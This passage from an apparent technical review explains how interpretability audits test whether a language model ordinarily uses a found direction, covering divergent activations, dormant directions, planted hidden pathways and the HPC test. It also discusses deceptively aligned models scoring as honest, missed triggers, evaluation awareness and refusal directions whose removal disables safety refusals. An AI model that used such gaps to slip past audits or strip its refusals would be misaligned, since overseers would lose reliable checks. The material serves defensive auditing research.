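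Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what a system will do on untried inputs. A map assembled case by case is unlikely to do this. A linear map is more promising, because later layers can easily read information that is available as a weighted sum. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

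This is a reasonable defence of linear maps, but it doesn't settle which restriction to use, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of systems and tasks. They also understate what flexible maps can do. They write that the reversible networks could not learn the required maps, which is consistent with the results for the algorithm that copies the first object but not with the perfect scores on Pythia.

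Requiring the map to be linear also has problems. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA under a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues report that IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. They are inclined to trust the linear result but admit that they cannot justify this formally. They also say that researchers who train classifiers on activations argued for years about how powerful a classifier should be and never settled the question.

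A search limited to linear maps may also miss a variable that the model encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has shown a non-linear causal variable, but most researchers have looked with linear tools. An auditor who allows only linear maps therefore risks overlooking a deceptive objective, but allowing any map could make almost any account of the model's objectives fit. Auditors can check for this second problem by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If IIA is just as high there, the result is not evidence of what the model learned.

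### Activations that the model would not produce itself

A simple map does not guarantee that an intervention works through the model's usual mechanism. Even copying a single number from one natural run into another can create an activation that no natural input produces, which Grant and colleagues call a divergent activation.

Grant and colleagues use a disc to show how a patch can fall outside the range of natural activations. Suppose that each activation for a class of inputs consists of two numbers, and that these activations fill a disc of radius r. One activation lies at the right-hand edge and another at the top. A patch that takes its first number from the right-hand activation and its second from the top one is r units from the centre along both axes. Its distance from the centre is therefore √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, which puts it outside the disc. They also prove that if the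 natural activations form any convex shape (one without dents or holes), some patches will fall outside it unless the shape is a box aligned with the axes. There is no reason to expect a trained network to arrange its activations in such a box.

Grant and colleagues then looked for divergence in language models, using three common methods. They applied two of them to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One adds the difference between two average activations, and the other replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

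Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to compare natural and altered activations. If each set of activations is a pile of earth, this is the average distance that the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations. Divergence seems to be a normal by-product of intervening. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence does not by itself make a method invalid or its findings false, because its effect depends on what the rest of the network does with the altered activation.

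### A flip that goes through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a circuit small enough to check by hand. Its input is an activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit adds the three units together. If the sum is above zero, the input belongs to class A, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural activations, labelled A1, A2, B1 and B2.

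To turn class B into class A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages. Walsh and Barkett built their direction for open and closed outcomes in the same way. The average of A1 and A2 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of B1 and B2 is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), and the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
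| A2 = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 + difference = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 + difference = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, so an experimenter who saw only the last column would report a 100 per cent success rate and might conclude that the circuit uses this direction to represent class A.

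B1 flips only because unit 3 becomes active. That unit is inactive for all four natural activations, so the circuit never uses it to recognise class A. The flip shows that the circuit can output "A" through a hidden pathway, but not how it ordinarily does so.

B2 flips through unit 1, which also recognises A1, but the altered activation is still unnatural. Its fourth number is 0.5, whereas both class-A activations have 0 there. The flip depends on that number, because with h₄ = 0 unit 1 would compute 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0 and the circuit would still output "B". An auditor who checked only which units were active would miss this dependence and approve the flip.

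Grant and colleagues note that the flip disappears if the experimenter first moves the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. For both B1 and B2, this mixture is the class-A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The circuit gives it a sum of zero, and so classifies the average of two class-A members as class B. Even before any intervention, the average represented class A poorly, because the circuit recognises A1 and A2 by different units.

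The same thing can happen when every unit involved is active in ordinary runs. In another example by Grant and colleagues, a layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the network's decision depends on whether y is positive. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base, for which y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, for which y = −1. If the experimenter copies only h₂ from the source, the base becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y falls to −1. The decision now matches the source's, as it would if h₂ carried the decision. In fact the patch only broke a balance that natural inputs always preserve. Grant and colleagues think such exact balances are unlikely in real networks, so the example proves that the error is possible but gives no reason to think it common.

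### Harmless divergence and dormant changes

Many unnatural activations don't undermine a researcher's conclusion. In the circuit with three units, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any activation leaves every unit unchanged. In unit 1, for example, the change is 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. The activation A1 would become (3, 0, 6, −3), which is far from any natural activation but has the same effect on the circuit. Such changes form the null space of the weights. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all changes that leave the output of a whole stretch of network the same on a given set of inputs. For instance, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, a patch that replaces 0.2 with 3 makes no difference.

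Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. The change (2, 0, 5, −3) does not affect a claim about what the units compute, but it would undermine one about how much each of the four numbers contributes to unit 1, because it raises the contribution of h₁ and lowers that of h₄ by the same amount. An auditor can therefore certify an intervention as harmless only for a particular claim in the report.

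A more troubling possibility is a dormant change, one that has no visible effect in the contexts the researcher tested but alters the output in another. Grant and colleagues show this by giving their circuit a third possible output, C, and a number v that stands for the context. The circuit compares three scores and picks the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter:

score A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

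score B = 0.25

score C = unit 3 + v − 1

On the altered version of B1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other two units are 0. Scores A and B are both 0.25, and score C is v − 0.5. If every test has v = 0.5, score C is 0, the circuit outputs "A", and the intervention seems to work as intended. At v = 0.9, score C rises to 0.4 and the circuit outputs "C". This would not happen without the intervention, because unit 3 is 0 on natural activations and the circuit cannot output "C" until v exceeds 1.25. The altered version of B2 does not have this side effect, because it leaves unit 3 at 0.

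In a language model, v could be anything in the surrounding conversation that the test prompts held fixed. Suppose auditors subtract a direction from a model's activations to make it more honest, and see only honest answers in 200 short dialogues. The altered activations might still produce some other behaviour in a long coding session. To rule this out, the auditors would have to test every context, which Grant and colleagues call infeasible. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions diverge outside the null space and test whether the effects depend on context.

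They also found a sign that divergence makes alignments generalise less well. In an artificial classification task, they learned alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another. The more the interventions diverged from natural activations during training, the lower IIA was on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variance. This is a correlation in a simple setting, so the same figure can't be assumed to hold for language models.

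### The dispute over dormant directions

An earlier paper by Makelov and colleagues, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), describes a related danger in using DAS. They built an example in which patching along a direction changes a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the researcher had in mind. They called this an interpretability illusion. Grant and colleagues describe the illusion as combining a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant direction, along which activations do not vary between inputs but a change would affect the output.

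An invented network with three numbers, r, x and d, shows how this can happen. r is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", x is a copy of r that no later layer uses, and d is 0 on every natural input. The network computes r + 2d and outputs "yes" if the result is positive, so on natural inputs its answer depends only on r.

Suppose the base has r = −1, x = −1 and d = 0, so its answer is "no", and the source has r = 1, x = 1 and d = 0, so its answer is "yes". Copying x alone from the source into the base has no effect, because the network does not use x. Copying d alone has no effect, because d is 0 in both runs. But patching along the diagonal between x and d, so that the base takes on the source's position along that diagonal, raises both x and d by 1. The network then computes −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 and outputs "yes". The patch has transferred the source's answer without changing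 r, the only number the network ordinarily uses. Restricting the alignment map to rotations does not exclude this patch, because the diagonal is a linear direction.

Wu and colleagues responded in 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argue that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a method rather than evidence of a fundamental flaw, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Jørgensen and colleagues also make the point about definitions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

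The disagreement about definitions matters less once an auditor states the claim. If a cause is anything whose manipulation changes the output, the diagonal in the invented network is a cause of the answer, and the capacity claim about it is true. The ordinary-use claim is still false, because d never changes in an ordinary run. Grant and colleagues similarly observe that any change along a dormant direction is divergent by definition, because natural activations do not vary along it.

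We don't yet know how often a search in a real language model ends up on such a direction. Grant and colleagues show that altered activations commonly leave the natural range, but not how often this recruits a hidden pathway. This uncertainty is a reason for auditors to be cautious, because a constructed example is enough to show that they cannot distinguish the two situations by success alone.

### A deception direction found by optimisation

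Suppose an auditor uses gradient descent to find a direction at layer 30 that changes a model's honest answers into deceptive ones. The intervention works on 95% of held-out scenarios. However, the search scored directions only by their effect on the output. In the invented network, both the direction r and the diagonal between x and d would have received the top score. The auditor therefore cannot tell from a high success rate which kind of direction the search found. There is more reason to doubt an optimised direction than a difference of averages, because the search can try every route that produces the output, including routes the model never takes. But a simple difference of averages can also activate a hidden pathway, as the circuit with three units shows.

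Even together, a classifier that distinguishes deceptive runs from honest ones along a direction and a patch along it that controls the output do not establish that the model ordinarily uses that direction. The diagonal passes both kinds of test. Its natural activations differ between "yes" and "no" because x copies r, and patching along it controls the output because changing d does, but the network's ordinary answer depends on neither x nor d.

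The mistake would matter most to an auditor who wanted to clear the model because the direction stayed inactive. If x stops following r on some new type of input, the model could deceive while its position along the diagonal still looks honest. The auditor would have been monitoring a by-product that happened to accompany deception in the test scenarios.

Flexible alignment maps raise a different problem for claims that a model lacks a property such as deception. Suppose a deceptively aligned model answers every prompt in an audit honestly, so that its outputs on those prompts match those of an algorithm that simply answers honestly. If the audit prompts are treated as the full set of inputs, and the other assumptions of Sutter and colleagues hold, some map would make the honest algorithm a perfect causal abstraction of the model. A developer could then accurately report an IIA of 100 per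 cent for "the model answers honestly", even though the model is deceptively aligned. New prompts would help only if the model behaved differently from the honest algorithm on some of them.

The auditor can still report that adding this direction at layer 30 made the model deceive in 95 of 100 held-out scenarios, provided the report also states the intervention class. To claim that the model uses this direction to deceive, the auditor needs different evidence, from runs in which the model deceives without any intervention.

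## Checking whether the model ordinarily uses what was found

An auditor who has found a direction that changes a model's behaviour can run five checks before claiming that the unmodified model uses it. The checks that take the least effort come first, so that a failure can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Repeat the intervention on new pairs of inputs, with random directions, and on a randomised copy of the network.
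2. Compare the direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation.
3. Remove the direction as well as adding it.
4. Compare the altered activations with those of unmodified runs.
5. Test whether the effect depends on activity in later layers that does not occur in unmodified runs.

A direction can pass several of these checks and still work through a hidden pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The invented network that computes r + 2d is a useful test case because we know its ordinary answers depend only on r. If the diagonal between x and d passes a check, that check has failed to detect the wrong mechanism.

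### New pairs, random directions and randomised networks

Held-out pairs show whether an effect extends beyond the inputs used to learn the direction. But a flexible map can succeed on held-out pairs even in an untrained network, so the auditor should also run the whole method on a copy of the model with randomised weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict the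 review's sentiment from them.

A correction for multiple comparisons would remove chance correlations, but not an effect that is well above chance and still no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network. The auditor therefore needs both the correction and the comparison with a randomised network. The paper calls passing the randomised-network test a "low bar". An auditor can make the test stricter by randomising only one block of layers, or by using a checkpoint saved partway through training. If a deception direction works equally well in a checkpoint from before the model could deceive, it is little evidence of a learned mechanism for deception.

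Auditors can use random directions to test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines did as well as trained sparse autoencoders at causal editing. A good control differs from the real intervention only in what it represents. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, compares labelled features with the same number of random ones, spread across layers in the same way. For a steering direction, the auditor should apply the control at the same size, layer and token positions as the real intervention.

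These controls don't address hidden pathways that formed during training. New pairs may activate the same pathway, an untrained network doesn't contain it, and a random direction is unlikely to activate it. In the invented network, the diagonal turns "no" into "yes" on every new pair.

### When a part does more than the whole

Copying the whole activation from the source run involves no training, so its effect can't be a product of the search. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses that effect as the reference for every learned direction. Learned directions often have a larger effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. It is strange for part of an activation to have a larger effect than the whole, so the higher score may not mean that DAS has isolated the variable more cleanly.

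Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how copying part of an activation change can have a larger effect than copying the whole change. As long as the network responds roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Suppose that the source run's activation differs from the base run's by (1, 0), and that the output score is the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole activation raises the score by 1. Copying only the part of the change along a line at 22.5 degrees to the first axis moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the score by about 1.21. The rest of the change, (0.146, −0.354), lowers it by about 0.21. The second number is the same in both natural runs, so the larger effect depends on a change that did not occur between them.

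DAS tends to select such directions because its usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to the last activation before the output and changed only the objective, so that the target was the effect of switching the whole input. This removed most of the excess. Earlier in the network, DAS with the usual objective produced a larger effect than copying the whole activation at most sites, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. An auditor should be suspicious of a direction that works at such a site. The comparison should use the size of the effect, because IIA counts only whether the output is right and so can't show the excess on pairs where copying the whole activation already succeeds.

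Copying the whole activation is an imperfect reference. Doing so at only a few token positions mixes two runs, and in one Pythia model this moved the output by 120 per cent of the effect of switching the input. A direction can also match the reference without being genuine. In the invented network, copying the whole activation from a "yes" run into a "no" run changes r from −1 to 1, which raises r + 2d by 2. Copying along the diagonal raises d by 1, which also raises r + 2d by 2, so an auditor who relied on this comparison would find no excess.

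### Adding and removing the direction

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing it tests whether the model needs it. For a direction v of length 1, the auditor removes the activation's component along v:

h_new = h − (v · h)v

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They distinguished safety refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request because of its training, from general refusal, in which it declines a harmless one, for instance because it has been instructed to refuse everything. They computed the safety refusal directions from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the general refusal directions from refusing and affirmative answers to the same harmless question. From each set of 200 pairs, they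 extracted up to five directions. They then used a language model to judge whether the steered answers were refusals, and counted an answer as a success only if it was also coherent.

For safety refusal, adding a single direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. For general refusal in Llama, the success of adding directions levelled off at about three directions, but removing them was ineffective in all four settings that Wang and colleagues tried. In Qwen, removing the directions for general refusal did change refusals, but it also made many answers incoherent. Such damage could suppress almost any behaviour, so this result is weak evidence about refusal in particular. An auditor who had only added the directions would have missed both problems.

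The contrast is probably weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength when adding directions, but removed them from a default range of middle layers. A better choice of layers might have made removal work. The study also covers only two fairly small models.

Even if a well-run removal experiment leaves the behavior unchanged, the model may still ordinarily use what was removed, because another pathway may take over. *The Dead Salmons* discusses this problem as overdetermination.

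Successful removal does not prove that the model ordinarily uses a direction either. In an ordinary "yes" run of the invented network, r and x are 1 and d is 0. Removing the component along the diagonal leaves x at 0.5 and d at −0.5, so the network computes 1 − 1 = 0 and answers "no". In an ordinary "no" run, the same removal gives −1 + 1 = 0, which is also a "no". The network now answers "no" to everything, as if it had lost the information it needed, although r has not changed. The diagonal therefore passes both halves of the test. Passing also does not show that a direction is unique, since Wang and colleagues found several different directions in Qwen that controlled safety refusal about equally well.

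### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

The remaining checks compare altered runs with natural ones. Testing how well these checks work requires knowing which interventions succeeded for the wrong reason, and nobody knows this for an ordinary language model. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four real models ranging from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B.

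In one task, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" to continue phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, the gender task, they had to choose between "he" and "she" to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

Here x is the input to a later layer at the last token, u is a fixed direction, and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value that u · x reached on any benchmark prompt, so the unit was inactive on all of them, and they confirmed that the model's answers did not change. An intervention that pushes u · x above b switches the unit on. They planted 24 units at a time. Half used directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so that an intervention could activate these units by overshooting. The other half used directions with little natural variation, as in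 the example by Makelov and colleagues.

The planted units influenced the output in four ways. "Silent" units wrote to the output directly. "Hijack" units drove one existing neuron, and "distributed" units drove 64. These three are visible, meaning that individual units leave their natural range when the pathway is active. "In-range" pathways drove 128 neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

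Because Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, they could label every intervention. An intervention was a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, which differed in features such as the model, task, layer and type of pathway.

### Distance from natural activations

Auditors can compare an altered activation with natural ones by measuring how far it is from them. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural activation. The local-PCA distance is the distance to a flat surface fitted to the nearby natural activations. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average natural activation, relative to how much natural activations vary in that direction. Auditors can also compare steered answers with unsteered transcripts, but similar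 text can come from different computations.

Liu and Chen scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5. Neither nearest-neighbour nor local-PCA distance scored above 0.62 for any model, task or type of pathway. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. An auditor who found a small distance reassuring would have been misled. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let a small, typical-looking shift change the answer, whereas genuine successes often need a larger one.

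Distance thresholds also produce false alarms. Liu and Chen used three distance measures on a small artificial network. With each one, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the harmful cases also flagged more than 90 per cent of harmless changes that later layers ignore.

Grant and colleagues propose a better procedure, though they say it tests for harmlessness only approximately. It isolates the part of an altered activation that lies outside the natural range, adds that part to other natural runs, and checks whether their outputs change. On the artificial network, it flagged only 4 per cent of the harmless changes. In the language models, however, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

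*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, automates a distance check. It flags a patch when the Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2, and treats it as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. But a successful patch is supposed to have a large effect, so this rule classifies nearly every successful patch that leaves the natural range as harmful. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, distance did not reliably identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. An auditor should report how far an intervention moved the activations, but should not accept or reject a mechanism on that basis.

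### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own method examines the neurons in the MLP of each layer after the intervention. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's numbers separately. If an intervention works only because it pushes some of these neurons outside their natural range, forcing them back into it should undo the intervention's effect.

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer and each later neuron, record the range that contains the middle 99.8 per cent of the neuron's values.
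2. Run the intervention. Record which answer the model gives and the margin LD, which is the difference between the scores of the two answers.
3. Run the intervention again, but clamp every later neuron to its range for that answer. If a value is outside the range, replace it with the nearest end. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the corrected values from the one before. Call the new margin LD_clamped.
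4. Calculate how much of the margin disappeared, and divide by the typical size of the margin on natural prompts.

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is therefore

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on natural prompts|

The sign makes the formula work for either answer, and the maximum sets HPC to 0 if clamping strengthens the answer. A value of 1 means that clamping removed as much margin as a typical natural run has.

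The three-unit circuit from the previous section illustrates this if we treat the sum of its units as the margin. Unit 3 is always 0 on natural class-A inputs. The altered version of B1 has a sum of 0.5, all from unit 3, so clamping reduces the sum to 0. The natural sums are 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0, so their median is 0.125 and HPC is 0.5/0.125 = 4. For the altered version of B2, unit 1 is 0.25, the same as for A1, and the other units are 0. Clamping therefore changes nothing and HPC is 0, even though the activation that produced these values was unnatural.

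Clamping every neuron can also hide a problem. Suppose that in the invented network with r, x and d, one later neuron carries r and another carries 2d. After the diagonal patch, they are −1 and 2, so the margin is 1 and the answer is "yes". In natural "yes" runs, they are always 1 and 0. Clamping moves both neurons to those values, which again gives a margin of 1, and HPC is 0. But the evidence for "yes" now comes from the clamp, which changed the first neuron from −1 to 1.

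A strict version of HPC clamps only neurons that are almost never active in natural runs with the same answer. Here it resets 2d but leaves r alone, so the margin falls to −1 and HPC is 2. The strict version has the opposite weakness, because it misses pathways that use neurons the model often activates. In the benchmark, it scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, so auditors have good reason to run both versions.

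Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activations close to natural activations with the same answer before clamping. This "local" version might detect an unusual combination of neuron activations even if each one is within its range. The table gives the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and two tasks.

| Method | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
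| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC, every neuron clamped | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, local version | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping every neuron worked well on visible pathways, but Liu and Chen treat that result as a sanity check because these pathways have the property that HPC tests for. The results on in-range pathways are more informative. There, clamping alone scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The local version raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's is/are task, but scored 0.48 on Qwen's gender task, no better than guessing.

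The scores also vary between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. An auditor who runs the test once should not put much weight on the exact figure.

### What an optimised search finds

Liu and Chen trained DAS on the models with planted pathways and tested it on held-out pairs. On the gender task with visible pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. An auditor who checked only held-out accuracy would have mistaken the mechanism Liu and Chen added for the model's own.

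The natural mechanism was more competitive on the is/are task. At most 7 per cent of successes in GPT-2 depended mainly on visible pathways, compared with up to 76 per cent in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways less often, in 6 to 25 per cent of its successes on the gender task.

Another experiment prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which activations varied most. If these contain the genuine signal, any remaining success must come from elsewhere. On the gender task with visible pathways, the restricted search still changed the answer in roughly 8 to 26 per cent of cases, and 76 to 100 per cent of those successes were pathway-dominated.

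These figures do not estimate how often DAS is wrong in practice, because Liu and Chen made the pathways strong enough that overshooting by one natural standard deviation would shift the margin by about 3. The experiment shows that DAS will use an easy shortcut if one exists, but not that ordinary models contain such shortcuts.

### How often unmodified models show the same sign

Liu and Chen therefore ran the same interventions on the four models without planted pathways and counted the successes with an HPC above 1. For standard interventions, including whole-activation patches, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8 per cent for any model and task, and zero in most cases.

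The restricted search also rarely found hidden pathways. When it excluded only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction, it succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends over more directions than the two excluded. So when an auditor uses the restricted search as a test, success after excluding the known direction does not by itself indicate a hidden pathway.

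Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with an HPC above 1 in 49 of its 154 restricted successes on the is/are task. Results were similar when Liu and Chen excluded four of the most variable directions. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token and involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs but were outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may compensate for clamping in ways that make HPC too high.

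The low rates are reassuring only to the extent that the test can detect wrong-mechanism successes. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The test caught 80 to 94 per cent of those that used visible pathways but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range ones. If 20 per cent of an unmodified model's successes relied on in-range pathways, the test would flag only about 0.5 per cent of all successes at a 2.6 per cent detection rate, which is below the reported maximum. The results are therefore good evidence that visible pathways rarely explained these successes, but they provide almost no evidence about in-range pathways.

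HPC also doesn't cover pathways through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that inside the network the excess effect of DAS ran mostly through attention, so a low HPC does not rule out the kind of inflated effect they describe.

### Keeping the search close to natural activity

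Researchers can try to stop DAS from learning bad directions instead of catching them afterwards. Liu and Chen added a penalty to its objective that grows as activity in later layers moves away from that in natural runs with the intended answer. They tested this only on GPT-2. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the success rate from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. Among the remaining successes, the pathway-dominated share fell from at least 98.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent. For an auditor who cares about the model's own mechanism, that reduction is worth the lower success rate.

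In the restricted search, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92 to 100 per cent of those that remained were still pathway-dominated. The genuine directions were unavailable, so the search had little else to use. The experiment also does not show whether the penalty deters DAS from using in-range pathways, because in these runs DAS did not rely on them even without the penalty.

Grant and colleagues use an auxiliary loss that acts on the altered activation itself. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs where the algorithm's variables have the values that the patch is supposed to produce. They average these to get a target h_target, and train the alignment map to reduce

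L_total = L_DAS + ε × [½‖h_altered − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_altered, h_target)]

L_DAS is the usual objective, and ε sets how much the extra term counts. The first part of that term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model used earlier to demonstrate divergence, small values of ε brought the altered activations closer to natural ones while IIA stayed about the same.

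They also tried a version that applies only to the directions carrying the algorithm's variables, and used it in place of the usual DAS objective. On an artificial classification task, the earth mover's distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA remained above 0.99. The resulting alignments also transferred better to a group of classes left out of training.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. The loss reduces distance at the patched site, and Liu and Chen found that distance there was a poor guide. The average can also be a bad target. In the three-unit circuit, the average of the two class-A activations falls in class B, so pulling a patch towards it would work against the intended result. Liu and Chen did not test this loss on their planted pathways. The penalty on later layers currently has better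 evidence, though from one small model.

### Applying the checks to deception

Liu and Chen tested models of at most 7 billion parameters on choices between two words, and none of their tasks involved deception. Their only comparison with an instruction-tuned model used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen without the chat format. A deceptive answer may be several paragraphs long, with no single token that determines whether it is deceptive. To use HPC, an auditor would need to construct cases where deception depends on one token, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when a user asks whether it deleted a file.

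HPC also requires natural runs that produce the same output as the intervention. If the auditor steers an honest model into lying, the comparison needs examples of the model lying without steering, which may be rare or absent. Instructed lies are easier to obtain, but their internal representation may differ from that of uninstructed lies. Starting from recorded lies and intervening to make the model honest is more practical, because the comparison then needs natural honest answers, which are easy to collect. The auditor still needs some unsteered lies, so this test can't be run if the model answers honestly throughout the audit.

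Suppose an auditor has 60 recorded runs in which the model lied about deleting a file, and wants to claim that a direction at layer 30 was responsible in 48 of them. In each run, the auditor resets the activation along that direction to its value in a matched honest run and checks that the answer changes. They then repeat the altered run with later neurons clamped to their range in natural honest runs. Suppose the change survives in 48 runs under both the full and the strict version of HPC, and changes of the same size along random directions rarely have this effect. The auditor can then report that the model's lies in those 48 runs depended on the direction and that the tests detected no hidden pathway. The report should also give the tests' detection rate on pathways planted in the same model, including in-range ones.

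## Carrying the result over to inputs that were not tested

Suppose the auditor's tests had shown that all 60 recorded lies about deleting a file depended on the layer-30 direction. The company that plans to use the model wants to know whether the same will be true in deployment. It might not be, for four reasons.

On untested inputs, the model may switch mechanism. For instance, it may use the layer-30 direction to lie in short dialogues but another route in long coding sessions. The audit may also have missed a trigger. If one input in 10,000 sets off the deception, 3,000 random tests will miss it about 74 per cent of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Evaluation awareness, where a model represents that someone is testing it, creates a difference between audit and deployment that more audit prompts will not remove.

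Finally, later training may change what the direction does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, uses the term "semantic drift" for shifts in the meaning of internal representations between layers or training checkpoints. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that developmental milestones are very consistent between training runs that differ only in their random seed. But this finding is about when a mechanism develops, so an auditor can't use it to predict what a particular direction will do after an update.

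### One task, several mechanisms

Much of the evidence for mechanism switching comes from studies of circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. Its faithfulness is 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing only the wording, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task, using three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7.

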